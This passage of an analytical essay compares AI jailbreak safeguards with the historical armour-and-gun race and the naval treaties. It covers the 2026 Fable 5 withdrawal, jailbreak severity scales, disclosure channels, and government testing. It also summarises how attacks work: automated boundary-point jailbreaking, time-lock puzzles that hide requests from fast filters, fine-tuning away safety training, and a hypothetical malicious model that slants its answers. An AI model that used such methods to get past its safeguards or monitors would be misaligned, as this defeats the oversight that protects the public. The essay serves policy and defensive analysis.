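Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, but softened the effect on users by sending blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, which answered instead. In the month before the launch, it also doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It began keeping business customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, a policy unpopular with customers who wanted none of their data kept.

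According to its help pages, Anthropic charges users for certain requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those its biology classifiers stop. This makes failed attacks more expensive, but honest users also pay when their questions are blocked by mistake. Anthropic limits the charge to the categories where such mistakes are rarest.

Keeping safeguards secret can reduce false alarms. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with one set of safeguards that users could not see. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that a hidden one can be narrower and so block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off within days of the launch, apologised, and began telling users whenever these safeguards acted.

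### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security organisations. A bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made faster progress. Davies, who leads the institute's attacks on models, wrote in a post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) that his team had a jailbreak for single harmful questions within a few hours. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a longer hacking task.

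On Thursday evening, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a bypass. This surprised many people because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

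Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. The export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

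The two sides disagree about whether this was avoidable. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argues that a narrow bypass does not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. The company wrote that if it did, no leading developer could release a new model.

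The government said it was concerned about who might use the models. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the order named military intelligence users in China and Russia. Nolan also mentions a report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. The basis for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

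Anthropic's main defence was that other models could find the same software flaws. This is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration did little harm, but it only partly answers the government. An official told Axios that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. If so, a gap in Fable 5's safeguards could be a concern even when the first thing someone obtains through it is trivial, just as a small hole in a ship's armour matters more when an ammunition magazine is behind it.

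Anthropic, though, believed the technique had reached only the safety margin, and most of the outside experts who spoke up sided with it. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so she was not a random reader. But more than 80 security executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

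AI Village, which has run public tests of AI safeguards at the hacking conference DEF CON, helped write the letter and explains its reasoning in *On Fable and Export Controls*. It agrees that determined attackers can get past AI safeguards, but objects that this is true of every language model, so no government could consistently demand perfect resistance. It also argues that withdrawing Fable 5 made software less safe, because programmers were using such models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploited them.

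The wide margin probably contributed to the dispute. When a company blocks more harmless behaviour, people will more often get the model to do something it was supposed to refuse, and each case looks like a failure of the safeguards. Anthropic later began working with other companies on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained its new classifier to block the reported technique. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, though Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that it reserved the right to reimpose them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

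This repair caused extra false alarms for programmers who had nothing to do with the bypass. Withdrawing the model was far more disruptive, because every user lost all access to it for nearly three weeks, including the great majority whose sessions had never set off a classifier.

### Narrowing the margin

Anthropic set the widest margin for biology at launch, blocking almost all requests on the subject. The company thought Fable 5 could really help someone develop a biological weapon, and dangerous requests in biology often look like ordinary research. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the organism that causes the disease. Refining the classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so Anthropic released the model with a crude classifier and improved the classifier afterwards.

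Anthropic improved the classifier on 7 August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from outside experts, listed harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Professional biologists gained little, because requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to the weaker model.

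Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful requests, but does not report what share of them it misses. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much of the 85% came from a better classifier and how much from a narrower margin.

The next change, to the hacking safeguards, plainly involved both. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that these safeguards would step in about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of the reduction came from greater precision, and the rest from letting the new model look for software flaws, though not write code to exploit them. Finding flaws was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June.

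Anthropic is also trying to reduce false refusals by checking the person instead of the request. Security specialists and biologists who pass its vetting can use Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for their field. A vetted virologist can ask questions that would be alarming from a stranger, while the classifiers stay strict for everyone else. But vetting takes time and excludes people. At its launch in September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations, and biologists outside the programme still had their research questions sent to a weaker model.

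## Limits set by agreement or by governments

A navy could also cut what it spent on guns and armour by persuading its rivals to spend less. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 capital ships, including some still under construction. The three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy the following February.

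### The naval treaties

| Agreement | Limits on a new battleship | Pause in building |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | Ten years, with a few exceptions |
| London, 1930 | Unchanged | Extended to the end of 1936 |
| London, 1936 | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns, or 16-inch if Japan or Italy stayed out | None |
| London protocol, 1938 | 45,000 tons, 16-inch guns | None |

The Washington Treaty also capped each country's total tonnage of capital ships at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. To make the figures comparable, the negotiators defined a "standard" tonnage that left out fuel and reserve water for the boilers.

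Engineers could have built much larger ships and guns than the Washington Naval Treaty allowed. Britain had ordered four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons and was designing battleships with 18-inch guns, and Japan had plans for 18-inch guns too. Both countries cancelled these ships because of the treaty. This is good evidence that the agreement set the limit, since neither engineering nor enemy guns had stopped ships and guns from growing.

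For most existing ships, the treaty barred changes to the main guns and side armour. It let navies add up to 3,000 tons to each ship for protection against torpedoes and aircraft, which later sank most of the battleships lost in the Second World War.

The limits covered size but not quality, so they allowed tougher plates and the heavier American shell of 1939. Navies also shifted to building cruisers, because the treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. The London treaty of 1930 capped the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines for Britain, the United States and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept those caps.

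### Why the limits held and what ended them

Five navies owned nearly all the world's modern capital ships, so only five governments had to agree to limits. A battleship took several years to build in one of a few large shipyards, where foreign naval attachés were very likely to notice it. All five governments also wanted to save money after the First World War, and Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in return for a promise by Britain and the United States not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

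Governments could see that a country was building a ship more easily than they could find out its weight, and the treaties provided no inspectors. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* docked at Gibraltar for repairs, and the British discovered that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit for cruisers. Germany, which had accepted the 35,000-ton limit for battleships in agreements with Britain, built the *Bismarck* at nearly 42,000 tons.

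Politics did more harm to the treaty system than cheating did. Many Japanese officers saw Japan's smaller quota as both an insult and a danger. In November 1930, a few months after Japan signed the London treaty, a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted it. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of the next conference when the other powers refused to let it have an equal fleet.

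Japan laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937, less than a year after the limits expired. It displaced about 64,000 tons, nearly double the old limit, and carried 18.1-inch guns. Japan could not build as many ships as the Americans, so its planners wanted individually stronger ships. They expected the Panama Canal to stop the Americans from building anything as wide. The navy hid the ship behind screens and officially described its guns as 16-inch.

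The other navies had prepared for this with escalator clauses, which allowed a country to exceed a limit if a country outside the treaty built ships that threatened it. Such a clause makes signing safer, because a country that keeps its word won't be stuck with weaker ships, but one outsider can then release every signatory from the limit. When Japan rejected the 14-inch limit in 1937, the United States put 16-inch guns on the *North Carolina* class, whose armour it had designed to resist 14-inch shells. Early in 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan to confirm that it was building nothing over 35,000 tons. Japan refused, and they raised their limit to 45,000 tons without knowing what Japan was building.

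The Americans built the *Iowa* class to the higher limit but used most of the extra weight for speed and longer guns. They also designed the *Montana* class, with much thicker armour, but cancelled it in 1943 when carriers mattered more. The treaties held down guns and armour for about fifteen years, and soon after the contest between them resumed, aircraft made it less important.

### Jailbreakers have nothing to trade

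Each country that signed the Washington Naval Treaty had both guns and armour. A limit on guns reduced the damage its fleet could do to an enemy, but it also kept its own armour effective for longer, so every signatory gained something in return.

Jailbreakers have no such reason to agree, because they have no safeguards of their own to protect. Nobody could negotiate for them either. The rules now emerging for jailbreaks bind only the companies that defend models, and most set a minimum, whereas the naval treaties set a maximum. These rules do not halt the contest, so they are not agreed limits like those in the Washington Treaty.

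Navies under treaty limits were tempted to secretly build more than they had promised, whereas an AI company held to a minimum standard is tempted to do less, because weaker safeguards annoy fewer customers and take less time to prepare. Weak safeguards should be easier to detect than an overweight cruiser, since outsiders can buy an account and try to jailbreak the model. But outsiders can't see a company's monitoring as easily, and their tests may violate its terms of use.

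### A common scale for severity

After the export-control order on Fable 5, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Companies and governments had no agreed way to decide which findings were urgent. The draft that Anthropic published in early July covers hacking only and scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
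- Breadth is the number of different harmful tasks on which it works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise this level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

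Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe. If a jailbroken model did the same today, the jailbreak would get level 0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

The bypass that Amazon reported in June would probably also get level 0 under this rule, if Anthropic is right that other models could do the same work. The scale contains the argument that Anthropic had just used in its own defence. The argument is reasonable, but officials were also worried about what else the gap might expose, and under the draft they would have to persuade reviewers to raise the level. The discoverability score can also become outdated, because a technique that only a trusted researcher knows scores zero but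 would get the maximum score as soon as someone posted it online.

Measuring harm against whatever else is available raises the same problem as the escalator clauses. A developer that keeps to a fixed limit may lose business to less careful rivals, but if the limit moves with the rivals, the accepted risk can gradually rise. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question. In April 2025, OpenAI put something very like an escalator clause in its safety framework. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the other developer.

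The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since produced its own version of the severity scale. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (10 November 2026) describes it as a proposal modelled on CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws. The scale grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. The Forum can ask its members to use it, but in testimony in June its executive director listed only six: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list did not include SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, or the Chinese companies that release open-weight models. Membership also doesn't guarantee strong safeguards, since FAR.AI broke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300.

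### A common response

A shared scale is most useful if everyone who receives a report acts on it. Anthropic plans to start countermeasures immediately against jailbreaks in the most severe class, such as one that someone is using to cripple power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any real route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies required a confidentiality agreement with no end date, and it was unclear whether a researcher who signed one could warn another company whose model had the same weakness. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted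 evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the severity scale but object to companies grading their own failures. A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to understate a jailbreak's severity. It may even prefer not to answer, because a record of known risks could help someone sue it later. They propose an independent clearing house that would grade each report, tell every affected company and government at once, and let the researcher publish after a fixed time for repairs. Software security has had such a body since 1988. In July 2026 researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to that body, but the project is at an early stage and companies don't have to respond.

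Outside pressure seems to have mattered more than the size of the risk. Anthropic opened a much freer channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks after the government forced it to suspend Fable 5, but kept the restrictive channel for weapons jailbreaks. The shared pressure in 1921 was the price of battleships, and for AI companies it may be the fear that a competitor's careless release will bring government controls on all of them.

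### The Minimal Standard and rival yardsticks

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026, is the closest thing to a common minimum. It specifies attacks that a leading model should withstand, all of which other developers already block in products on sale. A developer therefore can't easily object that the standard is unachievable, although it might object to the expense. Version 1.0 starts from a set of popular jailbreak techniques and ways to combine them.

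*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that passing doesn't certify a model as secure, because it may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Failing is more informative, since it means the model lacked known defences. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard for products they buy, or use it to decide which models need the most testing. The standard has no legal force so far, and FAR.AI expects to raise it as attacks improve.

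Attackers can turn to the weakest capable model, so strengthening its safeguards hinders them more than further strengthening those of the best model. A minimum standard would do this, but only if every capable model met it. Publishing the standard can also tempt developers to prepare for the test, as American armour makers did between the wars. FAR.AI reduces this danger by keeping some of its attacks secret.

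The naval negotiators agreed on a definition of tonnage before they set a limit, but there is no agreed measure yet of an AI model's resistance to jailbreaks. FAR.AI measures the dollars needed to find a universal jailbreak. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance of a break within one attempt, which for chemical weapons in November was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Converting either figure into the other would require knowing how much a persistent attacker gains from further attempts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares eight open-weight systems with and without attacks, but uses only single-message attacks. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines resistance to attack with willingness to answer harmless questions, which would penalise a model that refused everything.

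*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or how much stronger they should become as models improve. Until there is one, two companies could both promise "strong" safeguards and mean very different things.

### Government testing before release

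Companies have let the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, mostly voluntarily. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to expand this testing for models that advance the state of the art in areas important to national security. It would give American officials early access to both the model and its safeguards, and its staff would work beside them. It would also tell the government about significant jailbreaks and hand over each new safeguard for independent testing. Anthropic wants such rules to become law and to apply equally to all leading developers.

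The American arrangements are hard to assess because much of the detail is secret. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for pre-release testing, and that the White House announced one in August without publishing it. Companies may not feel free to refuse, since the export controls in June had already led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

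Every navy knew the 35,000-ton limit and could design ships to fit it. If a government keeps its threshold for AI safeguards secret, companies can't design to meet it, and rivals can't tell whether officials treat them all alike. It makes sense to keep the attacks secret, but a government could follow MLCommons, which publishes its method and withholds the details that would help an attacker.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attack and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce this with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The law doesn't state how hard a model must be to jailbreak, so companies still largely choose their own standards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked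 numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

Testing before release can prevent a company from selling a model with obvious weaknesses, but it can't show how well the model will resist people who keep trying to jailbreak it for months afterwards and share what they find.

### Reaching the attackers

Governments can still restrain people who would never sign an agreement. Breaking into computers and making chemical weapons are crimes in most countries, whether or not the criminal used a chatbot. The threat of prison can deter attackers whom the police can identify and arrest, but it does little against a foreign intelligence service. A law against jailbreaking itself would let governments act against attackers earlier, but it could also discourage researchers who report weaknesses, some of whom already worry about legal action.

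Account bans work faster than courts, although an attacker can often buy another account. Companies can make this harder by checking who customers are before giving them the most dangerous abilities. According to Anthropic's draft, work such as breaking into a client's network to test it is legitimate or harmful depending on who does it and with whose permission. Fable 5 was to block such work until Anthropic had better ways to limit it to trusted users.

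The Washington Treaty also restricted suppliers. Its signatories agreed not to build other countries any warship that exceeded the treaty's limits and not to sell them their own warships, so a country outside the treaty could not buy a larger battleship from the shipyards best able to make one. Checking customers likewise puts the obligation on the company that supplies the model and does not require attackers to agree to anything.

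An agreement among suppliers fails when another supplier stays outside it, as Japan's shipyards did after 1936. The developer of an open-weight model can't ban users or take the model back. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's adoption of such models is narrowing its gap with the United States. An agreement among American companies to check their customers would then restrict access only to abilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

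## Where the comparison fails

Armour is a good precedent for jailbreaks only if the two contests share the features that shaped the outcome for armour, and they differ in several important ways. Some of these differences favour defenders of AI models, so safeguards could do better than armour did.

### No formula for a jailbreak

A naval designer who knew an enemy shell's weight and speed could estimate the plate thickness needed to stop it, although the early formulas were sometimes wrong by a fifth. Small changes in the shell usually had small effects. By the square law, a shot with 10% more energy could pierce wrought iron about 5% thicker.

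No formula does this for text. Mia and colleagues tried nine attacks against a range of defences on two models, and found that a defence's success depended heavily on the model, the attack and the part of the system under attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that even within a single model, the computing needed for a jailbreak varied by a factor of up to five between categories of harm. Davies described a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects, and nobody could have calculated one time from the other.

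The formulas for armour were less dependable than this contrast suggests. They described shells and plates that testers had already tried, and inventions such as face-hardened plate and capped shells made the old figures wrong. Jailbreak research also has some regularities, such as the line Howe and colleagues drew relating the attacker's compute to the defender's. But that line is an average over many texts, and it can't show whether a particular message will get past a particular product's safeguards.

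Without a formula, a developer can't calculate a safety margin before releasing a model and has to rely on tests that may miss something. An attacker also has to find jailbreaks by trial and error, which takes time and may attract attention. It is unclear which side the lack of a formula hurts more.

### Limits on what filters can guarantee

A thick enough plate would stop any given shell, and the only limit was the weight a ship could carry. For AI safeguards, there are mathematical reasons to doubt that any amount of effort would be enough. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no fast filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. A filter here means any separate program that checks prompts or answers, including classifiers.

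The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are calculations that are quick to set and slow to solve. The setter multiplies two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*. The puzzle is to find

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

which is the remainder when *r*, raised to the power 2^*t*, is divided by *n*. Someone who knows only *n* has to square *r* again and again, *t* times in a row. Extra computers don't seem to help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The setter has a short cut, which is to replace the exponent with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

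If *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver needs ten squarings. The setter works out that 2¹⁰, or 1,024, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and so needs only 2⁴. Both get 16. With much larger primes, setting the puzzle still takes moments, but solving it takes as long as the setter chose.

Ball and colleagues consider a prompt in which the solution to such a puzzle is the key to a hidden request. The model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't, so to the filter the prompt looks like any innocent one. The theorem depends on four assumptions:

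- The filter runs much faster than the model. Companies have a good reason to build filters this way, since a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would itself need safeguards.
- The filter sees only text and can't look inside the model.
- The model solves the puzzle and does what the hidden request asks. Ball and colleagues construct a hypothetical model that does this, and concede that its behaviour may be contrived.
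- Time-lock puzzles are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe.

The third assumption limits the result most. The theorem shows that a model with this weakness could exist, but not that any model on sale has it. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that looked artificial at first have often led to real attacks. In 2016, thieves used such a flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network to steal over $60 million.

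A second theorem covers filters that check answers, including filters with more computing power than the model. It assumes a malicious model and a kind of harm that is hard to recognise from the text, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company drop certain kinds of client. Where harm is easy to recognise, according to the paper, a filter for answers is trivial to build. Instructions for a known chemical weapon are probably much easier to recognise than a slanted business plan, so this theorem matters less for the classifiers that companies care about most.

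A filter's easiest task is to stop a model from revealing a known secret, such as a password. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a filter that searched each answer for a fixed list of secrets, and reports that it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the test eventually failed. Harmful advice is much harder to filter, because nobody can list all the ways to word it.

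Tests with looser definitions of harm have found that some harmful answers persist despite filtering. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested several kinds of filter on a range of language models, giving the filters increasing amounts of computing. The rate of harmful answers fell, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter. This is weak evidence that more computing cannot bring the rate to zero, because Dutt and colleagues identified harm by keywords, which could miscount an answer that names a danger while refusing to help with it. Some of their filters also relied on keywords.

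Developers can avoid the second assumption by looking inside the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that outside filters miss the most informative evidence, and that an attack has already succeeded by the time a filter reads the answer. Anthropic's probe already looks inside the model, and Cunningham and colleagues found that it seemed to detect different warning signs than a text classifier does, so the two together could protect better than either alone. Google has worked on the same approach, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites research in which probes detected risky conversations reliably, often earlier and with less compute than classifiers that read text.

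Probes come with no guarantee either, but no navy ever had armour that stopped every gun. Although the theorems rule out a filter that is certain to catch everything, they allow safeguards that make an attack take more effort than it is worth, so they favour attackers only slightly.

### Copying an attack

Each of the *Inflexible*'s guns weighed 80 tons, and a second gun took as much metal as the first. A rival navy that wanted the same weapon also needed a factory able to make it. In 1874 Britain's chief naval designer, Nathaniel Barnaby, visited a French steelworks to learn why its steel was better, then ordered French steel for two British ships. According to Breemer, Britain launched its first ship with breech-loading guns in open barbettes in 1887, ten years after France launched the *Amiral Duperré*. Part of that delay was a choice, because the Royal Navy long preferred muzzle-loading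 guns, but even a navy that wanted to copy a weapon at once would have needed years.

A jailbreak is text, and copying it takes almost no effort. Some of the jailbreaks that FAR.AI used in July 2026 came from parts already on public forums and code repositories. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that a person could find those parts in about fifteen minutes. Some jailbreaks also work on models other than the one they were made for. When Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared attacks on one open-weight model and tried them on another, the attacks succeeded on 15% of the harmful requests.

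The cost of finding a jailbreak may matter only to the person who finds it. If someone spends $20,000 to find one and shares it with 1,000 others, the average cost is about $20 per person. Guns never became cheaper in this way, although gunmakers did spread design costs over many sales.

A jailbreak that 1,000 strangers know, however, is likely to reach the developer too, and heavy use makes it easier to spot. Defences are also easier to copy than armour was. A plate protected one ship, but a new classifier, once trained, can protect every user's conversations, and other companies can train their own by the same method.

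Free copying still helps attackers more, because many of them want to copy, while some developers have not adopted even well-known defences.

### Repairing the defence

The *Inflexible* took seven years to build. According to Breemer, the next guns could already pierce its two feet of iron by the time it was launched. The navy could do little about this, since better protection generally meant a new ship.

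Anthropic put a new classifier on Fable 5 within 18 days of the government's order in June 2026, and the repair reached every user at once. The UK AI Security Institute regularly helps companies make such repairs. Davies described finding weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and in Anthropic's classifiers, reporting them, and helping the companies fix them.

Quick repair shortens the time an attack is useful. If attackers find a new universal jailbreak every 90 days and the company blocks each one after 18 days, the model is open to attack 20% of the time. If the company took 90 days to block each one, the model would always be open to attack, even though jailbreaks were just as hard to find. Similarly, a battleship that faced a gun able to pierce its armour from its first day at sea remained vulnerable for the rest of its career.

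Anthropic has to know about a jailbreak before it can block it. Researchers at a large company reported the bypass of Fable 5 in June, but a criminal would have kept it quiet. Anthropic hopes to detect unreported attacks by monitoring, but expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks. A repair may stop only one version of an attack, and anyone who has already saved the instructions will still have them.

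A company that runs a model on its own computers can now respond to attacks faster than many attackers can find new ones. Navies seldom had that advantage, so this difference clearly favours defence.

### Practising on the real target

Anyone with an account can practise jailbreaks on a deployed language model for a small fee, and can automate the attempts. Gunmakers could not fire at an enemy battleship thousands of times before a war. They practised on plates that they or a navy had paid for, and each shot ruined some of the plate.

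In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, often shortened to AISI, published the results of an automated attack on two of the strongest systems then in use. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* gives these figures:

| Target | Attempts | Cost | Average score on harmful questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | about $330 | 25.5%, or 68% with extra prompting |
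| OpenAI's classifier for requests to GPT-5 | 800,000 | about $210 | 75.6% |

The score measures how many of the expected technical details the answers contained. Without the attack, Anthropic's system scored zero on average. Each attempt cost about a twentieth of a cent or less. In Anthropic's public trial, hundreds of people had found only one universal jailbreak.

These prices leave out most of the work a real attacker would have to do. AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. AISI has withheld some of the details and all of the working jailbreaks.

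The accounts that AISI used were also exempt from bans. If Anthropic had closed an account after every 100 attempts, and each new one had cost $40, the attack would have used up 6,600 accounts and cost $264,000, or 800 times the reported price. No gunmaker faced this obstacle, because the enemy could not watch every trial shot and take the gun away.

AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would stop this kind of attack. A classifier usually judges one conversation at a time, and a single failed attempt reveals little. The institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations, where hundreds of thousands of similar attempts should be easy to notice. Both companies developed countermeasures after AISI showed them the results.

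Bans work much better against people searching for a jailbreak than against people who already have one. If each attempt carries a 0.1% chance of a ban, someone who makes ten attempts has a 99% chance of keeping the account, while someone who makes 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. A person who copies a reliable jailbreak may need only a few attempts, so monitoring has to detect the jailbreak while someone is still developing it, or soon after it spreads.

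Attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts, or practise on an open-weight model where nobody is watching. Practising on an open-weight model is less useful against a company that keeps its classifiers secret, because those classifiers may still block a jailbreak that worked in practice. Whether repeated practice favours attack or defence therefore depends on how well the company monitors its users and how easily attackers can replace a banned account.

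### Choosing the weakest model

A fleet that sank only its enemy's weakest ships still had to deal with the strongest ones, but someone who gets harmful help from the weakest model doesn't need the others. Being able to choose the weakest model is very valuable because companies' safeguards differ so much. Davies reported that his team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some companies' newest models and about five hours to jailbreak others. In FAR.AI's tests, the cheapest universal jailbreak for hacking was on Grok 4.5 and cost $24.

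Attackers of ships also looked for weak points, such as the hull below the waterline, where torpedoes struck, but they still had to reach the ship and couldn't remove its armour first. With an open-weight model, the attacker has a private copy and can change it. The download doesn't include the classifiers and monitoring that a company runs on its own computers, and the attacker can remove the safety training by training the model a little more on examples of harmful help.

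Developers can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of an open-weight model from the start. AISI tested this in October 2026 on models that work with proteins. Removing selected material from the training data worked and did little damage to other abilities, but the protection did not necessarily last after further training.

The remaining protection is that open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Perfect safeguards on the best closed model would therefore keep a given hacking ability out of reach for only about half a year.

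Open models can fall further behind closed ones in ability even as the delay between them shortens, because progress has sped up. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, if the best closed model was eight months ahead of the best open one, it could complete tasks about twice as long. The institute has since found that the doubling time has shortened. If it is now four months, a lead of five and a half months corresponds to tasks about 2.6 times as long.

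That lead helps defenders, who can use the strongest models to find and repair software flaws before weaker models catch up. It helps less against biological or chemical weapons, where there may be no flaw that anyone can repair in six months. Attackers' freedom to choose which model to target favours attack, probably more strongly than any other difference, except when they need an ability that only the best-protected models have.

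### Rising stakes

At worst, a shell that got through a battleship's armour destroyed the ship and killed its crew. Later ships were more expensive, so the loss grew, but it was still limited to one ship and crew. The possible harm from a jailbreak depends on what the model behind the safeguards can do, and models' capabilities have grown fast.

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks that usually require ten years' experience. In a biology study, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

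A rough formula shows why a steady success rate is not good enough:

expected harm = attempts × success rate × harm per success

If the number of attempts and the success rate stay the same but the harm from each success doubles every eight months, expected harm will be eight times as great after two years. To keep it level, developers would have to cut the success rate to an eighth. People would call an armour contest with the same numbers balanced, because the ratio of guns to plates would be steady.

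Doubling every eight months is only an illustration. A model that can complete a hacking task twice as long doesn't necessarily do twice the damage, and written instructions for a weapon are useless to someone who can't get the materials. Safeguards against biological misuse have also improved much faster than doubling every eight months.

A jailbreak may also leave the attacker with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests, however, that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

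Stronger models also help people repair software and develop medicines, so better AI could still improve safety overall. But it favours attackers in the contest with safeguards, because a safeguard's failure can do more harm when the model is more capable.

### AI on both sides

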